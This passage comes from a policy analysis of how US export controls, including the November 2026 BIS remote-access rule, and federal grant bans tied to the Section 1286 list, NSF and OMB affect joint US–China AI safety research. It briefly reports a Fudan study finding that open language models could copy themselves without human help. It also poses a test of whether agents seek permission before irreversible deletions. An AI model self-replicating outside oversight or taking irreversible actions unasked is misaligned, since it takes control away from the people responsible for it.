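In the second arrangement the chips stay in the United States, and the Chinese co-author starts the training runs from her office in Beijing. BIS has long held that providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud, like providing access to a hosted model, is not subject to the EAR. The November 2026 rule narrows that position, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

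The November rule still controls shipments of chips, but whether a shipment needs a license now depends partly on who will use the chips remotely. Under the rule's new section 744.24, anyone exporting or reexporting advanced chips, or transferring them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know the chips are for certain data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes these as data centers that will give entities based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, including China, "direct or indirect access" to a large amount of computing power. The rule therefore binds chip sellers and data center operators, not the researcher who logs in.

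A university in Illinois that buys chips from an American supplier and installs them on campus has not exported, reexported or transferred anything abroad. On that reading, the rule does not cover its cluster, regardless of how many Chinese co-authors use it.

BIS's wording leaves some doubt, because its summary refers to "overseas data centers" and its explanation to data centers "wherever located". Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the requirement as applying to any data center, anywhere. But a license requirement for exports and foreign transfers has nothing to attach to when the chips stay in Illinois. BIS also gave evasion through "third countries" as the reason for the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The rule uses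 "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a presidential order requires.)

The login can still lead to an export if it gives the co-author something other than computing time. Many clusters let users open shared folders, which may hold a company's private toolkit. The university should limit her account to public software and the project's own files. The saved copies of the model are results, so she may download them if the team is free to publish them. The EAR's separate limits on helping weapons programs and some military-intelligence users still apply to the Americans who run the cluster.

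### Renting chips in a third country

If the campus cluster is full, the team might rent chips in Malaysia, where section 744.24 can apply. According to Morrison Foerster, a license is required once a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) in total to customers headquartered in China or the other listed places. The 64 chips in the example provide about 1 million TPP, one-twelfth of the threshold.

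TPP measures speed rather than the total amount of computation, and Morrison Foerster mentions no minimum period of use. The team would cross the threshold if it used 760 H200s to finish a training run in less than two days, but would stay far below it if it did the same run on 64 H200s in three weeks.

A small project may still have trouble if it shares a data center with a large Chinese company, because the threshold covers all the data center's Chinese customers together. A data center that was already serving them above the threshold when BIS published the rule has 90 days from November 19, 2026 (until February 17, 2027) to get a license. BIS will review applications case by case. An operator that doesn't want to apply could limit its Chinese customers' use or drop some customers, including a professor who needs 64 chips.

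It isn't entirely clear whether a Chinese university counts as such a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "companies" headquartered in China in its summary but to an "entity" in its explanation. A university is an entity, and the May guidance also uses that word, so a team should assume that the rule includes universities.

BIS announced an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, but none for universities or open research. Section 734.8 doesn't remove the license requirement, because that requirement applies to the chips. The rules therefore treat a safety experiment above the threshold the same way as a company's training of a commercial model.

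The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if nobody in China will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. It is unclear whether an American university with a campus in Singapore counts as a company. Universities can ask BIS to clarify this in public comments until January 19, 2027. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so it may not be able to answer alone.

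### Using a machine and learning how it works

The EAR control technical information about a machine separately from the machine. Someone who submits a training job learns how long it took and whether it crashed, which does not help them make a chip. Using the cluster is therefore not in itself a release of technology, whether the user is in Beijing or in the American laboratory. A Chinese doctoral student there may train models on the H200s because the chips have not left the country.

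Hands-on access also raises a licensing question when a visitor needs unpublished information about the hardware. A visitor who replaces a failed part by following a manual on the manufacturer's public website receives nothing that the EAR control. But if an engineer from the manufacturer explains to him in confidence how the chip moves data between its processor and its memory, that explanation is technology. If it would help someone develop or produce a listed chip, giving it to a Chinese citizen may be a deemed export that needs a license, even if his university is unlisted. The same applies to the source code of the software built into the server.

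Looking inside the server is less of a problem, because the outside of a finished chip reveals very little about its design.

The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS has read the definition as requiring all six. A control on "use" technology therefore doesn't normally cover information that only explains how to operate a machine. Unpublished operating instructions are still technology, however, and probably classified as EAR99. The laboratory could normally show them to a visiting lecturer from an unlisted Chinese university without a license, but it may need one if the lecturer's university is listed. Even then, the lecturer could run jobs on the same machine using the public manual.

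If the team is free to publish its own measurements of the hardware, such as how quickly the H200s trained its model, it may send them to anyone.

### Running the jobs in the United States

In the third arrangement, the Chinese co-author helps design the experiment and posts her code in a public repository. The Americans run the experiment and send back the scores, logs and saved copies of the model. No license is needed if the team is free to publish these results, even with a listed partner.

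Section 734.8 sets no limit on how much computing may go into a result, and it has no exception for models that the recipient could not train itself. The Americans could therefore send the Chinese university such a model, even though the chip controls exist partly to keep Chinese institutions from training advanced models. The team could in any case post the same weights publicly.

Section 744.24 covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese entity. If the Americans rent the machines abroad, for example from a data center in Malaysia, the data center is arguably providing computing for the Chinese partner as well. That argument would be stronger if the Americans simply ran whatever the Chinese partner submitted, and weaker if they led the study and needed the results themselves. At 64 chips, this question matters only if the data center has enough other Chinese customers to approach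 the threshold.

The drawback is mostly practical. A co-author who can't reach the cluster can't stop a failing run herself or quickly try a different setting. She can avoid some wasted runs by first testing the code on a much smaller model, using machines her university already has.

### The case for closing remote access and the worry about small projects

Supporters of tighter rules argue that controlling chips makes little sense if a Chinese company can rent them in another country. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that China could "access our tech through the cloud" (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Tang also describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. John Moolenaar said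 in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had used such loopholes for years.

The argument is strong for large-scale training, since a developer that rents thousands of chips for months can produce much the same model as one that owns them. But an operator that rents out chips can watch for misuse and cut off access, and the customer has no chip to take apart or pass on.

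A rule written for such developers could also affect small academic experiments. Few university projects would cross its threshold on their own. A small project is more likely to lose access because a data center operator finds it simpler to refuse all Chinese users than to count the chips they use. Morrison Foerster raises a related issue for industry, calling the threshold and how it combines linked data centers key subjects for public comment.

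Lawler's bill could affect universities more directly because it would extend export controls to remote access itself. The bill has passed the House, according to Tang. If it becomes law, BIS could require a license for a co-author in Beijing to log in to the cluster in Illinois. Whether a 64-chip experiment needed a license would depend on the threshold and exemptions that BIS chose.

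## Federal grant bans: Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities

A federal agency may be unable to fund a joint experiment even if the experiment needs no export license. Grant rules restrict how American researchers spend government money, separately from the export laws that govern what they send to China. Since July 2026, grant rules have barred the Pentagon from funding joint research with Fudan University in Shanghai, even if the team plans to publish every result.

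The Pentagon takes its definition of fundamental research from NSDD-189, the 1985 directive behind the EAR exclusion. The EAR exempts the results of fundamental research from its controls, but a Pentagon-funded project with the same status is subject to a ban on working with certain Chinese institutions. A university that gets a written determination that its project is fundamental can publish without approval, but it has also confirmed that the ban applies.

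Other measures would extend such limits to more agencies, though most of them are not yet in force.

| Measure | Money it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 215 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 | Pentagon awards to universities | In force |
| The Pentagon's wider set of prohibited lists | Pentagon awards to universities | In force as department policy |
| Wolf Amendment | NASA funds | In force since 2011 |
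| National Science Foundation ban on restricted entities | NSF awards | Proposed |
| White House budget office rule | Grants from all federal agencies | Proposed, and blocked until December 11 |
| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act | Federal research awards | Pending bill |

### Who is on the Section 1286 list

Section 1286 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 requires the Pentagon to list foreign institutions that it considers a threat to the research it funds. The current list, from July 2026, added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, titled it *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*.

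Both universities matter to AI safety research. In December 2024, for example, a Fudan group reported that two openly available language models could make working copies of themselves without human help.

The list also includes Shandong, Sun Yat-sen and Xi'an Jiaotong universities, and all thirteen Entity List universities described earlier. It does not include Peking University, Zhejiang University or Nanjing University. The only part of Tsinghua University on the list is the Center for International Security and Strategy, a policy institute that has held talks with American experts on military uses of AI. A Tsinghua computer scientist with no post at the center therefore does not work for a listed institution.

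Some other entries cover a single laboratory. Huazhong University of Science and Technology is listed only for a defense laboratory that works on image processing, and Shenzhen University only for one that works on "intelligent information processing". The entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences is ambiguous. It covers the academy "and select affiliates" and then names ten, including the Institute of Computing Technology. Read literally, it includes the academy itself, and so perhaps everyone who works for it. But there would be little reason to select ten affiliates if the entry already covered the hundred or so others. An American who wants to work with an institute that the entry doesn't name should ask the Pentagon program officer before applying.

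The Department of War describes the listed institutions as "confirmed" to be engaging in activities that threaten national security, but the list contains no reasons for individual entries, including Fudan's.

### What the Pentagon may not fund

Section 215 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, as restated by the Department of War (2026), bars the Pentagon from making an award to an American university "for the specific purposes of conducting fundamental research in collaboration with" an institution on the latest Section 1286 list, or with that institution's employees. The restatement appears in a March 2026 decision matrix, a guide for officials who review research proposals.

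Under the matrix, the ban applies only to awards made for joint research with a listed institution, so a university would not lose all its Pentagon money because one professor worked with Fudan. AAU, an association of leading research universities, describes a provision in the previous year's defense act as prohibiting funds to universities "that conduct fundamental research in collaboration with" listed institutions, which could be read to mean that the whole university would lose its funding.

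Section 215 covers money for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. The Pentagon can usually spend research money for two years, so the limit still affects new awards. The introduction to the Section 1286 list describes the ban as effective from fiscal 2026 and gives no end date.

The matrix extends the ban, by department policy, to institutions and companies on twelve other lists. These include the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list) and a Homeland Security list of firms connected with forced labor. The ban therefore covers the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the Entity List but not the Section 1286 list. The Pentagon could drop these additional lists without asking Congress, although that seems unlikely at present.

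The matrix defines prohibited collaboration as research "identified in the fundamental research project proposal" that the applicant will conduct with a listed institution or its employees. This clearly covers a Fudan professor whom the proposal names as a partner. If the proposal does not name her and she joins a year after the award, her participation is not collaboration on a literal reading of the definition. But the introduction to the list bars the Pentagon from using "any funds" for fundamental research that involves a listed institution. A university that added her later would be relying on a definition written for reviewing applications, so it would be safer to ask first.

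The ban also covers research "using equipment from" a listed institution. If the Americans ran a Pentagon-funded experiment remotely on Fudan's computing cluster, they would arguably be using its equipment. Downloading an open-weight model that Fudan had released is different, because people don't ordinarily call a file of numbers equipment. The matrix doesn't define "equipment", so a team that builds its whole study on a listed company's model may want the program officer's view in writing.

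The matrix counts appointments and positions as affiliations, including unpaid, visiting and honorary ones, but excludes undergraduate and graduate students. A Fudan doctoral student who visits an American laboratory is therefore not affiliated with Fudan for this purpose unless she also has a job at Fudan, while a Fudan postdoctoral researcher is affiliated. If the student's supervisor in Shanghai helps design the experiment, the Americans are also working with the supervisor.

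The Pentagon's assistant secretary for science and technology can waive the Section 215 limit for an individual grant or contract, but only after finding that the waiver is in the national security interests of the United States. A safety project might meet that standard if, for example, it gave American researchers early knowledge of a dangerous flaw in widely used Chinese models. The matrix includes a waiver only for the statutory limit, with no explanation of how a university would get an exception for a partner on one of the other twelve lists.

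### Co-authors and the five-year look back

An American who has published with Fudan researchers can still get Pentagon money. Co-authorship with someone at a listed institution in the past five years falls into the matrix's middle category, between prohibited and acceptable. For this category, the Pentagon expects "mitigation", meaning steps to reduce the risk, which officials decide case by case. According to the matrix, co-authorship should not be a basis for rejecting a proposal.

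The category includes papers published before the co-author's institution was listed, because reviewers check whether the institution is on a list "at the time of review". An American who wrote a paper with a Shanghai Jiao Tong colleague in 2023 would need mitigation for a proposal that the Pentagon reviewed in December 2026, even though the university was added to the list three years after the paper.

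The text refers to publications in science and engineering journals. Read literally, it may not cover a NeurIPS paper with Fudan, although machine learning researchers publish most of their important work at conferences. Leaving such a paper off a disclosure form would still be unwise. Under the matrix, a pattern of omitted foreign affiliations and funding is itself a concern, and according to the introduction to the Section 1286 list, failing to report such ties may violate federal law.

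Mitigation is also required if an applicant received funding from China in the past five years, even from an unlisted source, or filed a patent in China on federally funded work before filing it in the United States. Joining what the law calls a malign foreign talent recruitment program disqualifies the applicant. These programs pay researchers for things such as transferring unpublished material without permission.

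International collaboration that involves none of these factors needs no mitigation. Pentagon rules therefore still allow an American to propose a joint safety project with an unlisted Chinese university, though many professors may not take the trouble.

### The audits at 30 universities

In August, the Pentagon also ordered 30 universities to review all the existing partnerships it had identified with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with organizations associated with rebranded Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-funded centers for language and culture. The universities had to assess whether these partnerships exposed "sensitive or export-controlled research" and adopt mitigation plans, which could include ending partnerships. They had to report by August 31, 2026, to remain eligible for future federal research funding.

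The order went further than the ban in Section 215, which concerns only what the Pentagon funds. It covered academic and financial ties as well as research, and the department's announcement did not limit it to projects that used Pentagon money. A university could therefore feel pressure to end a lawful project funded by a private donor, though the announcement required it to end only "problematic partnerships" where the university's own review called for that. The American Institute of Physics' science policy newsletter *The Week of Sept 14, 2026* (2026) listed universities' reviews of their Chinese ties among its main news.

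The audit gives universities a reason to keep good records of projects that rely on section 734.8. A university can answer the question about export-controlled research if it can show that the joint team was free to publish everything and which private tools it kept on the American side, though it may still have to explain why it wants the partnership.

### The National Science Foundation's plan

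For many computer scientists, the National Science Foundation (NSF) is a more likely source of money for academic work on AI than the Pentagon. On July 8, 2026, NSF announced a ban modeled on the Pentagon's. *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, an open letter to researchers, said that NSF would stop funding work with organizations on US restricted party lists and that reducing the risk of such projects was no longer sufficient.

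Under the plan, NSF grants could not pay for research with a listed organization or its employees. Senior researchers on a grant also could not hold a position at a listed organization, or receive research support from one, during the grant. An American with an NSF grant on computer vision would therefore have to give up an honorary chair at Fudan, even if the chair was in a different subject. But the letter would not stop her from writing a separate paper with Fudan colleagues if neither NSF nor Fudan paid for her work on it.

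Universities and senior researchers would have to certify compliance when they applied. The law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* noted that NSF had not made clear whether the policy would apply to existing grants, and that NSF might also ask for certifications with payment requests. A false certification is more serious than a missed form because the False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its loss from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for federal money.

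The plan would remove many of China's best engineering schools from NSF projects, but it leaves out Peking University and almost all of Tsinghua. A report in *Science*, excerpted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, described it as a ban on working with nearly all Chinese research institutions, which seems too strong. RPI's staff guidance, *General Research Security Requirements*, explains that the ban applies to partners on the lists, whatever their country.

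NSF included the ban in a draft of its general grant rules, the Guidance on Financial Assistance, and received more than 3,200 comments. The American Council on Education objected on behalf of higher education groups that the draft also adopted many disputed provisions from a separate White House proposal, including rules on suspending grants (ACE, 2026). NSF then removed those provisions (Knott, 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*) and postponed any related changes until the White House rule is final.

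The revised draft of October 28 keeps the ban on restricted entities. According to FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), the draft ties the ban to specific government lists, adopts definitions from existing statutes, and protects attendance at international conferences where scientists exchange information openly. These changes resolve one of the main questions from the summer, whether a conference talk could count as collaboration. An American with an NSF grant could present her results in Shanghai and discuss them with Fudan's researchers.

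NSF took comments on the revision until November 27. In *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, published December 4, McKenzie (2026) called it a "watered-down version" of the earlier plan but reported that research organizations still expected it to complicate compliance and discourage useful partnerships. The restrictions were still a proposal, though NSF has said it intends to adopt the ban in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that NSF's research security chief told the House China committee in July that the ban would come "next year". The agency's acting head leaves at the end of December, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), and this could affect the timing.

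If NSF adopts the ban in its present form, the Pentagon will gain influence over civilian science, because each name it adds to its list can become off limits to NSF researchers too. The final rule should therefore specify whether the lists apply to a grant as they stood on the day of the award or as they change.

### A rule for every agency

On May 29, 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a much broader rule that would revise the conditions of federal grants in general. According to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026), political appointees would approve grants, agencies could end a grant whenever their priorities changed, and less federal money could go to international collaboration.

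The proposal's China provisions are modeled on the Wolf Amendment, which since 2011 has barred NASA from spending its funds on bilateral cooperation with China unless the FBI certifies the project. In *OMB Moves The Wolf Amendment Government-Wide*, Klein (2026) identifies two relevant provisions. Section 200.220 contains a ban concerning "covered foreign countries", and section 200.202(e) requires approval for research and development by foreign entities.

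A rule based on countries would cover partners that are not on any list. *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), an account of the *Science* report by the Chinese news site Guancha, gives the example of Omar Yaghi, a winner of the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, whom Tsinghua recently recruited from Berkeley. The NSF plan would let American grant holders work with him at Tsinghua, but the OMB rule would bar them from using federal money to do so.

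OMB first planned for the rule to take effect on October 1. It would have applied to new grants and to new installments of existing ones, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). So an existing safety project with Peking University could have lost its federal support when its next installment came due.

A stopgap funding law bars OMB from taking further action on the proposed rule until December 11, 2026. If Congress passes another funding law without renewing the block, OMB can resume work, but nobody has to follow the rule until OMB issues a final version. Until then, an agency may not refuse a grant because the proposed rule would forbid it, although the agency can adopt its own limits, as NSF is trying to do.

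### Pending bills and longer lists

John Moolenaar, the chair of the House China committee, wants Congress to write such a ban into law. The House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), a draft from May, would "prohibit certain federally funded research collaborations with certain foreign entities". The bill would bar federal grant holders from working on their funded research with people who have ties to a restricted organization, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 19, 2026* (2026). "Ties" could cover more than employment, so the definition could determine whether grant holders may work with a Peking University professor who advises the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence without pay.

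The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Moolenaar could reintroduce his, but Democrats will lead the next Senate.

He may be able to get much of what he wants without a new law. In October he asked the Pentagon to designate more than 100 additional Chinese institutions as national security risks. The Pentagon can add them to the Section 1286 list on its own authority, and the funding ban applies to the latest version of the list. A project with an unlisted partner could therefore become ineligible for Pentagon money after the professor starts writing her application but before officials review it.

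### One project and three sources of money

Suppose an American university and Fudan want to test whether AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, ask for permission before doing something they cannot undo, such as deleting a database. The universities will write the test together, run it on public models, exchange code every week and publish everything. Fudan will pay its own researchers. No funder can block publication, and Fudan is not on the Entity List when the project starts.

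The project needs no export license, whoever pays for the American side.

If an American professor names Fudan as a partner in a proposal to the Pentagon, officials must reject it unless the assistant secretary grants a waiver. The ban covers the collaboration itself, so it applies even if no American money would go to Shanghai. Officials can accept extra security measures as mitigation for past co-authorship, but not for a planned joint project with a listed university.

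She could propose to build the test alone and release it publicly. Fudan's researchers could then download and run it like anyone else. But if the two groups had secretly planned this division of work and kept meeting every week, they would still be collaborating, and the proposal would be misleading. A real partnership with Peking University instead of Fudan would avoid the ban, as long as the partner had no job at a listed institution. Any Chinese funding the American professor had received in the past five years would still call for mitigation.

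In December 2026, no rule in force bars the NSF from funding the project just because Fudan is on the Pentagon's list. The agency can still weigh the risk, and a reviewer who knows about the coming ban may judge the proposal more harshly. Once the ban takes effect, a new proposal that includes Fudan will fail because the university cannot truthfully sign the certificate. If the NSF makes the award before then, the ban may still apply to later installments, so the team could agree now on how each group would finish its part of the work alone.

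None of these funding bans applies if a foundation pays for the whole American side, but keeping federal money out is difficult. A doctoral student paid from an NSF grant may spend one day a week on the Fudan project, or the group may run the test on a cluster bought with a Pentagon grant. Whether Section 215 applies depends on an award's purpose, and a grant for a general-purpose cluster probably wasn't made for the joint research. The NSF plan is stricter, because the letter's opening describes a ban on spending any NSF funds on such collaboration. The simplest course is to pay the student from the foundation's grant for that day and rent separate machines.

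The acknowledgments need the same care. Researchers often thank every agency that supports them, including those that had nothing to do with the paper. If this paper's acknowledgments list the Pentagon, a congressional investigator may reasonably conclude that the Pentagon paid for research with Fudan.

Even with a clean separation, the joint paper will count as co-authorship with a listed institution for the next five years, so the professor's later Pentagon proposals will need mitigation. A young researcher who hopes for military funding may decide against a joint paper for this reason.

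### Whether open research with China harms American security

The House China committee argues that American taxpayers are paying for research that strengthens the Chinese military. In *CCP on the Quad*, the 2024 report that also criticized Georgia Tech, committee staff counted about 8,800 papers in which researchers funded by the Defense Department or intelligence agencies had Chinese co-authors, many of them linked to China's defense research. Moolenaar again argued for tighter limits in an October 2026 report. He proposed giving universities with strong security an advantage in funding and, without waiting for a conviction, suspending or debarring those that break the rules.

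The number is large enough to show that such work was common, but it doesn't show what China's military gained from it. A paper on birdsong counts the same as one on the strength of an alloy, and a funding acknowledgment doesn't reveal which co-author did what. The staff's argument that joint work passes on unwritten skills is better, but its strength depends on the subject. An engineer who learns to make a new kind of semiconductor in a shared laboratory gains a skill that could be used to build radar, which is much more than a computer scientist gains by learning to write better questions about deleted databases.

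Scientific societies and universities say the restrictions would damage American science. The American Physical Society's *Comment on Office of Management and Budget proposed rule* (2026) argues that international collaboration and peer review were central to making the United States a leader in science. Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist who had organized hundreds of colleagues against an earlier effort by Moolenaar, told *Science* that the NSF policy and the OMB rule would only harm American science. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reports that some academics warned the OMB rule could bring the two countries to a "near-complete decoupling".

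Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the OMB rule drew nearly half a million public comments, and that about 88 percent of the 50,000 the *Post* analyzed were negative. Commenters are not a random sample, and they were objecting to a rule that would change much more than work with China. The figure is evidence of strong opposition among people who depend on grants, but it does not measure how much the rule would improve security.

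Hu Dingkun (2026), in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, cites research by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favors military restraint. The institute found that joint US–Chinese papers fell by 20 percent between 2017 and 2024, while China continued to rise in measures of research quality and influence. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a ban to hold back Chinese science as a whole, but it can't show how fast China would have advanced with more collaboration, and it doesn't address the committee's narrower worry about particular military technologies.

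Hu also argues that NSF is stretching the lists beyond their purpose. He is right that the Entity List controls exports and does not restrict fundamental research, and that the list of Chinese military companies, which he says includes Baidu and BYD, concerns the Pentagon's suppliers. But a government that may not stop a professor from publishing with Fudan still has no obligation to fund that work. The stronger form of his argument is that a list made for one purpose can be a poor guide for another. For instance, a company's place on the forced-labor list is a good reason not to buy its goods, but it is not evidence of whether the company would misuse a safety test.

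The two sides are closer on lists than their public statements suggest. FASEB, which represents 21 societies and more than 100,000 researchers, thanked NSF for tying its ban to named lists, the kind of "targeted, defined" measure it had asked for. Universities point to the security measures they already take, which AAU has described, and much of their opposition is to vague terms and bans on whole countries. Denis Simon, a longtime observer of Chinese science and a former executive vice chancellor of Duke Kunshan University, doubts that lists will stay narrow. He told *Science* that the NSF policy would let Moolenaar have anyone he liked added to a list. The request three months later to add more than 100 names gives his concern some support.

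For AI safety, the committee's case is most persuasive when the Pentagon funds the research and the partner also builds weapons, because the same people could carry a technique from one project to the other. It is weakest for a public test on public models with a university that has no known military program. The OMB rule would treat both cases alike. The audits could provide better evidence than either side has now. Thirty universities had to tell the Pentagon whether their partnerships exposed export-controlled research. If the department published the totals without names, outsiders could see how often collaborations that began with publishable results had led to the sharing of export-controlled research.
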